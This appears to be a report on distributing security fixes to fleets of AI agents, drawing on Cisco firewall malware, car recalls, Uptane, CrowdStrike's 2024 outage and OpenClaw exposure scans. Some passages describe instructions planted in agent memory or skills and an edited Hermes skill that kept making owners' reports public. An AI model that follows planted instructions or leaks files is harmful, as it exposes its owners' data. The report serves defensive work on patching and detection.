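The best-documented recent case, an attack on Cisco firewalls, took two rounds of emergency orders. In September 2025, CISA told US federal agencies to find their Cisco firewalls, collect evidence from them, disconnect models that Cisco no longer supported and upgrade the rest. According to EPA's warning to water companies, *Identify and Mitigate Potential Compromise of Cisco Devices*, the intruders had altered read-only memory on some devices, which let them keep their access through restarts and upgrades. Such changes can defeat verified start-up, because every later check depends on the program that runs first.

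On 23 April 2026, seven months after the first order, the authorities disclosed malware called FIRESTARTER that had survived the September patches. Cisco (2026) lists seven series of affected firewalls and says the malware sits in the base operating system, underneath the firewall software. CISA (2026) warned that the intruders could return to a patched device without exploiting the original flaws again. At least one federal agency had been infected since before 25 September, according to SecurityWeek. CyberScoop reports that investigators found the malware because network monitoring picked up suspicious connections. US and British authorities called the campaign widespread but did not say how many victims there were, according to The Stack.

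FIRESTARTER also survived ordinary restarts, because it saved itself as the firewall shut down and reinstalled itself afterwards. Pulling out the power cord gave it no time to save itself. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, required providers to first check for signs of compromise, then install Cisco's patches on devices without such signs by 24 April, and finally unplug the devices by 29 April.

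Cisco prefers reimaging a device (erasing it and installing a fresh image) to unplugging it, because a sudden loss of power can damage stored data. After a confirmed compromise, it also tells owners to treat every setting as untrusted and to create new passwords, certificates and keys. FedRAMP's sequence put the search for evidence before the repair, which matters because unplugging a firewall clears its working memory, including any evidence there, along with the malware.

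### Comparison with a known good image

Reimaging works because the maker knows every byte that should be on the device. Let g be the maker's image and x the software on the device, each N bytes long. The number of differences between them is

D = |{i : x(i) ≠ g(i)}|

where i runs from 1 to N. D should be 0. An investigator who finds any other number has found a problem, even without knowing what the intruder did or why. Reimaging replaces x with g, so it removes changes that nobody has found as well.

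The comparison has to cover every place where software can be stored, and it has to be made at the right time. Cisco Talos found that while FIRESTARTER ran, it deleted its main file and undid its change to the start-up settings. Someone who compared only those files while the firewall was running could have concluded that it was clean.

An agent's learned state has no known-good copy to compare it with. Its memory is almost empty at installation, so nearly everything in it was added later, and the owner wanted most of those additions. A recent snapshot can still narrow the search for tampering. If last week's snapshot has 400 entries, and since then ten have been edited and 60 added, the owner has 70 entries to review instead of 460. The comparison can't show which of the 70 came from an outsider, and it misses anything planted before the snapshot.

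Firewalls also contain information that has no known good version. No manufacturer has a master copy of a customer's access rules, which is why Cisco's advice on settings takes much more work to follow than its advice on software. But a firewall's rules normally change only when an administrator changes them, and a company rebuilding them can work out which connections it needs. An agent's memory changes during ordinary work, and often nobody has a separate record of what it should contain, so treating all of it as untrusted may mean losing months of learning.

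An owner can freeze some of an agent's learned state to create a known-good version. Suppose a company runs 300 copies of a customer-support agent. Its staff could review the skills that one copy has learned, sign the approved ones and install them as read-only files on all 300. Any later difference from the signed version would be suspicious, as it is in firmware. But the copies could no longer improve those skills by themselves. And if the reviewers missed a planted instruction, the company would install it on all 300 copies with a valid signature.

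### Parts of an agent that can be treated like firmware

The firmware approach works unchanged for the parts that the maker supplies and the agent has no reason to edit.

| Part of the agent | Known good version | What the firmware approach can do |
|---|---|---|
| Harness, updater and container image | The maker's release | Check every byte, refuse old versions and fall back to a spare slot |
| Downloaded model weights | The files the provider published | Find altered files, but not flaws in the originals |
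| Bundled skills | The maker's release | The same as for the harness, if the agent saves its edits elsewhere |
| Settings | The maker's defaults only | Protect fixed limits that other settings can't override |
| Tuned adapter | The file as it was after training | Find later tampering, but not bad training |
| Memory and agent-written skills | None | Show what has changed since a snapshot |

This approach suits model weights, even though nobody can read a downloaded model to see whether someone has poisoned it. The owner can compare the model's hash with the provider's. After an attack like the one on NemoClaw, this would show whether the model file had changed, and the owner could download a fresh copy.

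The agent must not be able to tamper with the updater or the program that performs these checks. A phone's checks start from hardware that its apps can't rewrite. A company can run an agent's checks under a separate account or on another machine. Some hardware also supports attestation, which is signed evidence from a device about the software it is running.

Makers could also use rollback protection for bundled skills, such as the edited Hermes skill that kept making reports public. If that skill had security number 2 and the corrected version had 3, the harness could refuse to load anything below 3. The owner would lose the edited skill until they accepted the maker's version, but the agent would stop using the faulty upload command. The harness would have to store the minimum and each skill's number where the agent can't write. A skill the agent wrote from scratch would have no number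 to check.

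## What do over-the-air updates to cars show about fixing a fleet?

When a carmaker recalls vehicles in the US, it must fix the safety problem for free and report to the government each quarter how many vehicles it has fixed. A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, that run systems such as the brakes, steering and radio. Carmakers increasingly update these over the air, through the car's own internet connection. They have become very good at getting fixes installed, but installing a fix has not always been enough to establish that the cars are safe.

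### The 2015 Jeep recall

In July 2015, two security researchers showed they could take control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet. They got in through the radio, according to *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles to prevent hacking* (Krisher, 2015). The Register (2015) reports that an attacker needed the car's public internet address but no password.

Fiat Chrysler had written a fix, but the cars couldn't download it themselves. The company's filing with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the alternatives (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461*, 2017). From 16 July, owners could copy the update onto their own USB stick or visit a dealer. The company then announced a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles and mailed the owners USB sticks.

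The quickest protection came on 22 July (23 July according to Krisher), when the mobile carrier closed the port, or network entrance, that the researchers had used. Owners didn't have to do anything. Fiat Chrysler said that an attacker would now have to be within about 30 metres, and that only the roughly 3 per cent of owners who subscribed to a mobile hotspot were still at risk. But according to the recall notice quoted by The Register, the block might not cover every vehicle or other ways of getting in.

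According to the first quarterly report, from October 2015, about 880,000 of the cars still lacked the fix. The carrier's block was the main protection those cars had against remote attacks. It didn't inconvenience drivers, since they had no need for strangers to connect to that port.

Fiat Chrysler called the recall a precaution and never conceded that the cars had a defect in the legal sense. Similarly, Anthropic reduced the authority of Claude Code's memory files without accepting that Cisco had found a vulnerability.

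### How many cars get the fix

NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) covers recalls from 2010 to 2022 and finds that major makers had fixed 61 per cent of the vehicles by the fifth quarterly report. The study gives no separate rate for over-the-air recalls, but two large recalls allow a rough comparison. Their percentages below come from the makers' counts in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) and *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

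| Recall | How owners got the fix | First report | Fifth report | Last count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep and other Fiat Chrysler radios, 2015 | USB stick or dealer | 38% | 96% | 98.6%, July 2017 |
| Tesla Autopilot, 2023 | Over the air | 90% | 98.4% | 98.8%, January 2026 |
| Major makers' recalls, 2010–2022 | All methods | – | 61% | – |

Over-the-air delivery was much faster, although Tesla's first count came somewhat longer after its recall than Fiat Chrysler's did. By the fifth report, Fiat Chrysler's recall, which used USB sticks, had nearly caught up. Its cars were at most about three years old, and the recall had attracted a lot of publicity. In recalls from 2018 to 2022, makers fixed 84 per cent of vehicles when the oldest was up to three years old, 63 per cent when it was four to nine, and 34 per cent when it was ten or more. Older cars visit dealers less often and have changed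 hands more, so makers find it harder to reach their owners.

Comparing recalls by one maker removes some of these differences. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* covers 12 Tesla recalls that reached their eighth quarterly report in 2025. The five largest were all over-the-air software fixes, and they reached 96.5 to 99.7 per cent of cars. A recall of nearly 16,000 cars for faulty seat belts reached 87.4 per cent. The Washington Times (2024) reports that Tesla sent service workers to repair the belts by hand. NHTSA warns against comparing completion rates across recalls because parts shortages and delays affect some more than others, but a repair that needs no parts or appointment avoids those problems.

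The counts should be treated with some caution because NHTSA can't verify them. Tesla reported that none of its two million recalled cars had been scrapped, stolen or exported in two years, which is hard to believe when the oldest dated from 2012. Some of the 23,728 cars still without the fix are probably wrecks. Similarly, when a copy of an agent stops reporting, its maker may not be able to tell whether the owner deleted it or only disconnected it.

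Regulators will see more recalls that over-the-air updates can fix. NHTSA officials told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that the number of such recalls is growing.

### Uptane

A car's updater has to choose software for many control units that may depend on one another. Uptane, which extends The Update Framework to cars, does this with two repositories. The image repository holds all approved software, and the carmaker signs the lists of that software with keys that can stay offline. The director repository is online and selects the software each car should install. It has an inventory of the maker's cars that includes each car's control units and the keys that verify their reports.

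An update proceeds as follows:

1. Each control unit writes a short report containing its identity and the name, size and hash of the software it is running, and signs it with its own key.
2. A more powerful unit, the primary, collects these reports, adds the car's identity, signs the whole set and sends it to the director.
3. The director checks the signatures and compares the reports with its inventory. It then works out which updates are compatible and signs a list of instructions for this car.
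4. The primary downloads that list and the image repository's lists. It accepts a piece of software only if both repositories give the same hash and size for it.
5. The primary passes the software to the control units, which make their own checks before installing it. Less powerful units may check only the director's signature.
6. The units report their new software the next time the car contacts the director.

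Suppose a corrected camera program, version 3, works only with version 5 or later of the brake software. Car A reports camera version 2 and brake version 4, so the director lists both updates for it to install. Car B already has brake version 5, so the director lists only the camera update to bring it to the same safe combination.

The two repositories also limit the damage from a break-in. An attacker who controls only the director can withhold updates or choose a bad combination of genuine programs, but can't get a unit that does full checks to accept a program the image repository hasn't approved. An attacker who controls only the image repository can't tell any car to install a malicious program. The weak point is the car's report, because if an intruder takes over a control unit and its key, the unit can sign a false statement about what it is running.

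An agent maker could collect a similar report covering the harness, the model's name and each bundled skill. In the earlier Hermes example, the copy would report the hash h1 for its edited skill, which matches neither the faulty official version nor the corrected one. The maker would know that the copy had missed the fix, without seeing the owner's preferences. But it couldn't tell from h1 whether the agent had added a line about dates or removed the public upload command. This problem is rare with cars, because nearly every hash the director receives is of a program that the maker or a supplier wrote.

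### UN Regulations 155 and 156

Two United Nations regulations make update management a condition of selling cars in many countries. Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity and requires carmakers to monitor attacks on their vehicles after sale. Regulation 156 covers software updates. The European Union has applied both to all new cars since July 2024. The United States doesn't use this approval system.

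Under Regulation 156, a vehicle maker needs an approved software update management system, which is mainly a set of procedures and records. The maker has to identify each software version, know which other systems depend on it and find the vehicles that need an update. An approval authority assesses the system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years.

Before releasing an update, the maker must confirm that it is compatible with the target vehicles' configurations. The maker must also assess whether the update affects anything the authorities checked when they approved the vehicle type, such as braking or steering, or any other function needed for safe driving. The maker records the configurations before and after the change. A significant change may need a new or extended approval before the maker can release it.

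The RXSWIN identifies the software behind one approved function. The X stands for the regulation's number, so the identifier for steering, which Regulation 79 covers, is R79SWIN. Inspectors can read it through a standard connector in the car and look up which software versions it covers. A single R79SWIN may represent programs in several control units. The maker has to change it when new software leads to a new or extended approval, but can leave it the same after a minor correction. So the RXSWIN, like an agent's version number, doesn't necessarily identify the exact software installed.

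A car must have enough power to finish an over-the-air update and must be able to return to the previous version or a safe state if the installation fails. If the update could make driving unsafe, the car must prevent driving while the update runs. The owner must be told the purpose of the update before it starts and whether it succeeded after it ends.

These checks would catch many of the problems that old databases and missing libraries cause for agent updaters. They are less useful for learned state, because a maker can only test an update against configurations it knows about. Ten control units with three possible versions each give 59,049 combinations (3^10), but a carmaker can list these and rule most of them out. No developer could list everything that an agent's notes might contain after a year of use.

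### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot combined cruise control with automatic steering, and the driver had to supervise it at all times. NHTSA investigated crashes in which drivers had stopped paying attention. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a part. On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed recall 23V-838, covering about two million vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) notes that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings.

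Tesla's over-the-air remedy tightened attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs when Autopilot was used off highways, and increased monitoring just after a driver switched Autopilot on. It suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. On two models, it enlarged the warnings and moved them higher on the screen. It also gave drivers the option of switching Autopilot on with a single pull of the control.

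According to NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume*, the agency closed its original investigation because of the recall. At the same time, it opened a query, RQ24009, into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) dates the query to 25 April 2024 and lists the reasons for it: crashes in cars that had received the remedy, the results of preliminary tests, a part of the remedy that owners had to opt into and could easily reverse, and related updates that Tesla had left out of the recall.

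The single-pull option is the most instructive part for agent makers. With the older double pull, a driver who accidentally turned the wheel could cancel the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on, and might not notice it was off. With a single pull, the same movement cancelled both, and the car slowed noticeably. But on cars that received the option as an update, it was off by default and drivers had to find it in a menu. NHTSA's testers could change the setting while driving.

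A car counted as fixed once it had the update, whether or not its owner had turned on the single-pull option. If 98.8 per cent of cars had the update and a quarter of their owners used the option, about 25 per cent of the fleet would have its protection (0.988 × 0.25 = 0.247). The quarter is an assumption, but NHTSA asked Tesla for the actual number of cars with the option on and off each week in *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

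NHTSA had counted 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy installed. In nine, the car hit something or someone in its path. Six involved a loss of grip on the road, and five followed an accidental steering override, which the single-pull option was meant to address. NHTSA's list doesn't include the setting in those five cars, so it's unclear whether the option failed or was off.

Nor can the total of 20 show whether the remedy reduced crashes, since that depends on how far people drove with it. NHTSA therefore asked for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, both with and without the remedy. If c is the number of crashes and m the number of miles, the comparison is

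(c₁/m₁) / (c₀/m₀)

where 1 stands for driving with the remedy and 0 for driving without it. A result below 1 means fewer crashes per mile with the remedy. Small numbers make this uncertain. If a fleet averaged 20 crashes in a given distance, chance alone could easily produce anything from about 12 to 29. The season matters too, because Tesla began sending the remedy in winter, when roads are more slippery.

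A test is less affected by such differences. NHTSA's testers covered the camera that watches the driver and could not find a difference in when the warnings began between cars with and without the remedy. They tested only one condition, but it is a fairly serious one for a remedy meant to keep drivers attentive.

Tesla had also changed how sensitive the extra monitoring was after releasing it, so cars it counted as remedied at different times may have received different remedies. It had separately sent out updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and at high-speed turn lanes. NHTSA had raised both problems before the recall and wanted to know why Tesla had not included these updates in it. An agent maker could similarly add safety changes to ordinary releases without announcing them. Owners would benefit, but nobody could easily tell which change had fixed which problem.

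As of late 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome for RQ24009. Tesla has meanwhile stopped offering Autopilot on new cars, but that does not show how well the remedy works in existing ones.

NHTSA has accepted other Tesla updates more readily. In April 2026, it ended an investigation into a feature for moving the car remotely after Tesla improved the detection of obstacles and blocked cameras, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that in June the agency closed a case on power steering in about 376,000 cars after an over-the-air fix. In March 2026, however, NHTSA had moved its investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, to a stage that often precedes a recall.

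Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the US car safety regulator closed its investigation in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. Tesla had sent out an update in early 2022. The regulator counted 300 reports of the problem when the investigation opened, 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three so far in 2026, according to TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026). Some owners may have stopped complaining, but such a large fall is good evidence that the problem became much rarer. Agent makers could count complaints too, though an owner is less likely to notice an agent leaking a file than a driver is to notice a car braking on an empty road.

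### Updates that caused harm

A fast update system delivers mistakes as quickly as fixes. In November 2023, the electric-car maker Rivian sent some customers a software update with the wrong security certificates. The update left their displays unusable, although the cars could still drive. Rivian's software chief blamed human error, and the company cancelled the rollout. Even when a signature check shows that software came from the maker, the maker may have chosen the wrong file.

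A Jeep update failed more dangerously in October 2025. Jeep sent it to hybrid 4xe models over a weekend, and some of them then lost power while people were driving. Stellantis, which owns Jeep, withdrew the update and sent out a correction. The fault didn't always appear straight after installation, so a car could start normally, pass a quick check in the driveway and fail later on the road.

Agent updaters have the same weakness if they check only that the new harness starts. A faulty update to memory search might cause no trouble until the agent next needs a particular note. In a staged rollout, the maker releases an update to a small group first and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. This helps only if the maker waits long enough for such faults to appear, and there is less time to wait when the update fixes a security flaw.

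### Driverless taxis

Waymo controls its whole fleet of driverless taxis, so it doesn't have to persuade private owners to install updates. In May 2025, it recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles after collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. By then it had already updated the cars. NHTSA closed its investigation that July after reviewing the changes and Waymo's recalls.

A later recall was less clearly a success. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 taxis because the taxis could drive past school buses stopped for children. The company had installed new software across the fleet by mid-November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, kept reporting violations. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, opened its own inquiry.

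On paper, the recall had a completion rate of 100 per cent before Waymo filed it. The evidence that the problem remained came from the school district, which had its own records of what happened around its buses. Few agents have an outside observer like this. The nearest equivalent might be a bank that sees an agent's payments, or a mail service that sees its messages.

### A car fleet compared with an agent fleet

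Some of the carmakers' methods would need little change to work for agents. Each copy could send its maker a signed inventory, so the maker wouldn't have to assume that one version number describes them all. The owner would have to consent, since even a list of skill names can reveal what a business does, and some people choose open-source agents because they don't want to report to a maker.

A network block would also have suited the Ruflo flaw. A hosting company could have closed the exposed ports for its customers while they installed the fix, as the mobile carrier did for Jeep owners. Blocking is much less practical when an attack arrives in an email or on a web page, because the agent has to read those to do its job. If an agent depends on a hosted service, that service could also refuse requests from old versions of the agent.

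The regulator may be the hardest thing to reproduce. NHTSA can require crash data, test cars at its own centre and reopen a question after the maker has declared the fleet fixed. The Cyber Resilience Act gives European authorities some comparable powers over software, but they don't have decades of accident records to compare with. An agent's mistake may be recorded only in a private log, whereas a car crash usually leaves a damaged vehicle and often a police report.

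Cars are also easier to find than deployed agents. Each has a unique identification number, and registration records let the maker write to its current owner. OpenClaw's developers have no such records, so they can't write to someone who installed the agent a year ago and forgot about it.

Cars seldom rewrite their own software. Some learn from use, for example by adjusting when an automatic gearbox changes gear, but a mechanic can reset these adjustments and the car will relearn them within a few days of driving. An agent's owner would find it much harder to replace a year of lost notes about suppliers and customers.

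## How can a fix reach a whole fleet when the copies differ?

Carmakers in the US must report how many vehicles have received a fix, but no regulator collects such figures for agents that run on their owners' machines. The best public evidence comes from companies that scan the internet for copies of OpenClaw, but they mostly count the copies that strangers can reach, not the copies that lack a fix.

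### Exposed copies and vulnerable copies

A copy is exposed if a stranger can reach its control page over the internet, and vulnerable if it has a flaw that an attacker can use. An exposed copy may be fully patched and have a strong password. Copies that scanners cannot detect may still be vulnerable. For example, the University of Toronto warned that the attack through the owner's browser, CVE-2026-25253, worked even on copies that accepted connections only from their own machine.

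A scanner sends a request to every public address, usually on the port where OpenClaw normally listens, and looks for something distinctive in the reply. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* identified copies by the title of the control page. SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, compared the page's icon with those the project had used under its three names (Clawdbot, Moltbot and OpenClaw). Shodan and ZoomEye are searchable indexes of machines that answer such requests. These methods gave very different totals in 2026.

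| Date | Scanner | Copies found |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | More than 30,000 over the whole period |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214, at 28,663 addresses |
| By 12 February | SecurityScorecard | More than 135,000 |
| Late March | Unnamed "live checks" | About 500,000 |
| 31 March | Censys | 63,070 |
| May | Shodan | About 65,000 |
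| May | ZoomEye | About 180,000 |

Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) calls SecurityScorecard's higher figure a sharp jump from counts reported the same day. New installations can hardly explain a jump that fast, so the scan was probably still finding older ones. The 245,000 figure that circulated in May adds the Shodan and ZoomEye counts in Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026), so it double-counts any copy that appears in both indexes. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* treats the two counts as a range, which is more sensible.

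Comparing counts from different scanners can even reverse the trend. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports a fall of about 53 per cent in six weeks, from SecurityScorecard's 135,000 to Censys's 63,070. But Censys's count nearly tripled between January and March. Censys changed how it recognised OpenClaw during that time, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but there is little evidence of a fall. The figure of 500,000, which *ASTELD* (2026) repeats, dates from about the same time as Censys's 63,070.

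The number of vulnerable copies is even less certain. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 copies as open to remote commands, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* puts the vulnerable share at 63 per cent. Since 12,812 is only 32 per cent of 40,214, the larger share presumably includes other flaws. Most of the copies that Censys found required a token, a kind of password, for access, but that protection can be weak. Cruz, who describes Bitsight's scans in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a token.

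Scanners often check whether software is vulnerable by comparing its version number with the range in an advisory. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) points out that AI projects identify their releases in ways that break this comparison, such as by build counters, development snapshots or a moving "latest" label. A scanner can then miss a vulnerable copy or flag a safe one.

### How quickly owners update

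SecurityScorecard's February scan gives a rough idea of how many copies of OpenClaw had been updated. OpenClaw adopted its present name at about the same time as it released the January fixes. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026) reports that only 22 per cent of the exposed copies used that name ten days later, so at least 78 per cent were probably still running older code. Some may never have had an attentive owner, since many people were trying the program on cheap rented servers.

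Bitsight's daily scans suggest another reason. The number of copies with the oldest name was falling by early February, as expected, but the number with the second name, Moltbot, was still growing. Cruz could not explain why people kept installing it. An updater can't stop people from installing an old release, and each new installation adds another vulnerable copy to the fleet.

Later reports that year give no comparable percentage. In May, The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* reported that a "significant portion" of installed copies were running old versions, and that attacks on versions before 2026.1.30 went back to at least February.

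The best repeated measurement is of Ollama, a program for running downloaded models. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the whole internet for exposed Ollama servers almost every day from February 2025 to February 2026. For five known flaws, they checked whether addresses running a version older than the fix later ran a fixed one. Only 0.43 to 2.90 per cent did. The servers as a whole still became safer, mainly because old ones disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software.

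Those percentages probably understate how many owners updated. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, which left little time to observe an upgrade. An owner who updated and closed the port would disappear from the scan, and one who moved to another address would look like a new owner. Still, the typical version remained in use somewhere for 114 days, far longer than the typical address appeared in the scan.

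If agents follow the same pattern, a fleet could move to newer versions without any improvement in its learned state. When an owner rents a new server, installs the latest OpenClaw and copies over the old workspace, the change shows up as turnover in a scan, but any instruction planted in the workspace has moved to the new server too.

OpenClaw's developers could measure uptake better than an outside scanner can. By default, each copy checks for a new version once a day and sends its current version number, so the developers can see what share of the requests comes from each release. According to OpenClaw's *Usage telemetry and update checks*, the request contains no identifier, so the developers can't follow one copy from day to day. The request also doesn't include the model's name or anything about edited skills. Copies whose owners have turned off the checks don't appear in the data.

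### OpenClaw's automatic updates

OpenClaw uses a simple staged rollout. Its stable releases usually go first to beta users, who have chosen to try new versions early, but the developers can skip that step.

An automatic updater for everyone else arrived in version 2026.2.22, released on 23 February 2026. OpenClaw's *feat(update): add core auto-updater and dry-run preview* sets a delay of six hours after a copy notices a new stable release, followed by a further wait of up to 12 hours that differs between installations. If every copy notices the release at once and the waits are evenly spread, the share that has installed it after t hours is

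(t − 6) / 12

for t between 6 and 18. After nine hours, a quarter of the copies have the update.

The updater was off by default then and still is. OpenClaw's *Automatic updates* now describes a "built-in delay" with a spread but no longer gives the hours. Automatic installation also requires OpenClaw to run as a managed background service, so someone who starts it in a terminal gets only a notice. When an update is due, the updater waits for the agent to finish its current work, then counts down for one minute. If the agent is still working after 15 minutes, the updater proceeds anyway. An administrator can postpone the update once, by an hour.

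Spreading installations over 12 hours helps only if someone is watching the first copies and can withdraw a bad release before the others install it. In February 2026, an OpenClaw update blocked command-line access with a "pairing required" error, according to the OpenClaw Newsletter (2026). Owners can report a fault like that within minutes, but a fix that fails on some copies without an error message could go unnoticed for the whole 12 hours.

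### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike skipped the stages when it sent a new configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon security program. Microsoft estimated that the file crashed 8.5 million of them, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks.

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, found that the new file used 21 input values but the program supplied only 20. When the program looked for the 21st, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Earlier files had accepted anything in the 21st position, so neither CrowdStrike's tests nor months of normal use had revealed the problem.

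CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the machines that had already crashed could not stay on long enough to download a correction, so people had to repair them by hand. If the installations had been spread evenly over 12 hours, withdrawing the file 78 minutes after the first crash would have limited the damage to about 11 per cent of the machines (1.3 / 12 = 0.108).

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the program itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did neither for this type of file, which it sent out quickly so that Falcon could recognise new attacks. After the failure, it began releasing these files in stages too and gave customers more control over when they received them. An agent maker can easily make the same mistake with a revised system prompt, a corrected skill or a list of blocked websites, because none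 of these looks like a new program even though each can change what every copy does.

CrowdStrike's fault was also unusually easy to catch. It affected every Windows machine that ran a recent version of Falcon and loaded the file, so testing on a handful of machines would have revealed it. Agents are harder to test because a fault may depend on what a particular copy has learned.

### What 300 test copies can show

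Suppose a maker installs a fix on 300 test copies, and it removes the flaw from all of them without breaking anything. The maker can then be 95 per cent confident that the fix will fail on no more than about 1 per cent of copies (0.99^300 is about 0.05), or about 2,000 in a fleet of 200,000.

The result holds only if the test copies resemble the fleet. Suppose 5 per cent of the fleet, or 10,000 copies, have edited the skill that the fix corrects, and the updater skips edited skills, as Hermes's does. If all the test copies are fresh installations, none has an edited skill, so every test succeeds whether there are 300 copies or 3,000. The fix then fails on 10,000 copies in the fleet, five times the maximum that 300 successful tests seemed to imply.

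A random sample of 300 from the real fleet would include about 15 edited copies, and the maker would almost certainly notice the problem. Random sampling works less well for rarer faults. If the updater could merge edited skills but the merge lost the fix on one edited copy in ten, the fault would affect 1,000 copies, or 0.5 per cent of the fleet.

| Test copies | Edited copies among them | Chance of missing the fault |
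|---|---|---|
| 300 fresh installations | None | 100% |
| 300 chosen at random | About 15 | 22% |
| 150 edited and 150 unedited | 150 | Less than one in a million |

Statisticians call the last method stratified sampling. Its drawback is that with only 150 unedited copies in the test, the maker can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 2 per cent in that group, or 3,800 of the 190,000 unedited copies. Testing 300 of each kind would lower the limit for both to about 1 per cent.

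The number of kinds of copy can grow quickly. Two states of a skill, four models and three memory systems make 24 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take 7,200 tests. The maker therefore has to decide which differences could affect a particular fix. A corrected upload skill is probably affected by whether the agent has edited the skill, which model it runs on, and whether the owner's instructions mention uploads, but is unlikely to be affected by the agent's persona.

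It is also hard to find edited copies to test. Beta users could supply them, but people who like trying new releases probably update more often and customise more than most owners. The maker could also have test agents do realistic work for simulated owners for several weeks before installing the fix, but the simulated owners may never ask for the things that real owners do.

Each copy can do part of the testing itself. For example, OpenClaw's updater tries out a new release on a copy of the owner's settings and data. This checks the release against the owner's real configuration without sending it to the maker. The test can catch a release that won't start or can't read an old database, but it could miss one that starts normally and then makes the owner's reports public.

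A maker could also sort copies into groups without learning which group each copy is in. The update could contain the hashes of a skill's official versions and an instruction for copies with any other version to wait for a later stage. Each copy would check its own skill against the hashes and set its own delay. Volunteers in each group would still have to report results, or the maker would not know when to continue.

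### When attackers are already using the flaw

Every day spent testing a fix leaves copies open to attack. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites a study of open-source software in which 23 per cent of exploits appeared within a week and half within a month. AI has since made exploitation faster, so the first week matters even more now.

Let a be the share of unpatched copies that attackers break into each day, d the extra days of testing and H the harm from one break-in. The average harm per copy from waiting is roughly

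a × d × H

Let p be the chance that the extra tests would have caught a serious fault, b the share of copies that fault would damage and K the harm to each damaged copy. The average harm from releasing without the tests is roughly

p × b × K

Suppose attackers break into 0.5 per cent of copies a day, testing the fix takes two days, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the fix has a fault that would disable half the fleet. If a break-in and a disabled agent are equally bad, waiting for the tests and releasing the fix immediately carry the same expected harm (0.005 × 2 = 0.02 × 0.5). For most agents a break-in is worse, because a thief can keep using stolen passwords long after the owner installs the patch, so the maker should release the fix immediately. An agent that runs a hospital's appointments might be an exception. If nobody is exploiting the flaw, waiting two days adds little risk.

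Makers rarely know these values in time, especially a, but they can still reduce the risk by sending the fix first to the copies in most danger. A copy can read its own network settings, so the updater could remove the delay for copies that accept connections from the internet. This would not have been enough for CVE-2026-25253, which also threatened unexposed copies. Makers could also advise owners to turn off the affected feature during testing. OpenClaw's update service can attach a short note to its daily reply, so the project can send this advice to every copy that still checks for updates.

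Owners have their own reasons to delay updates, but Suwansathit and colleagues counted more than six advisories a day for OpenClaw. People running an assistant at home can't assess that many, so automatic updates are safer for most of them than deciding case by case.

### Copies that patches don't reach

Some copies will never install the fix, however carefully the maker releases it.

| Copy | Why the patch doesn't arrive | What might still protect it |
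|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | Nobody starts the update | A change by the model provider or hosting company |
| Fork | Its developers haven't adopted the fix | The same, or a warning to those developers |
| Pinned | The owner has fixed it at an old version | A minimum-version rule |
| Offline | It can't contact the maker | A signed update that someone carries in |
| With downloaded weights | No provider can change the model | A new model that the owner installs |

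A fork is a separate version of a program made from its code. OpenClaw had about 41,000 forks on GitHub in February 2026, according to the OpenClaw Newsletter. Many were presumably made only to propose changes, but anyone who runs an agent from a fork depends on the fork's developers to copy each fix into it.

An owner can also pin only part of an agent. When OpenClaw updates itself, a plugin pinned to an exact version stays at that version, even if it contains the flaw. Other copies can't update because they run on machines that are too old. *Who is left behind*, a study of app updates, lists outdated phones among the reasons that people don't receive new versions.

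A server-side fix changes a machine that the copies contact, so the copies themselves don't need updating. The provider of a hosted model can train the model to resist an attack. It can also refuse requests that contain a known planted instruction, which it can detect because the harness sends relevant memories with each request. These fixes protect even abandoned copies and forks, as long as they still use that provider. But filtering requests would miss an instruction that the agent had reworded, and neither fix reaches a copy running downloaded weights.

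Hosting companies can also reach many copies. CyberDesserts reports that about half of the OpenClaw copies Censys found in March were on servers belonging to Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Those companies could warn the customers running them or block the exposed port, as the mobile carrier did for Jeeps. Xu and colleagues also recommend that hosting companies send notices about Ollama, whose exposed servers are similarly concentrated.

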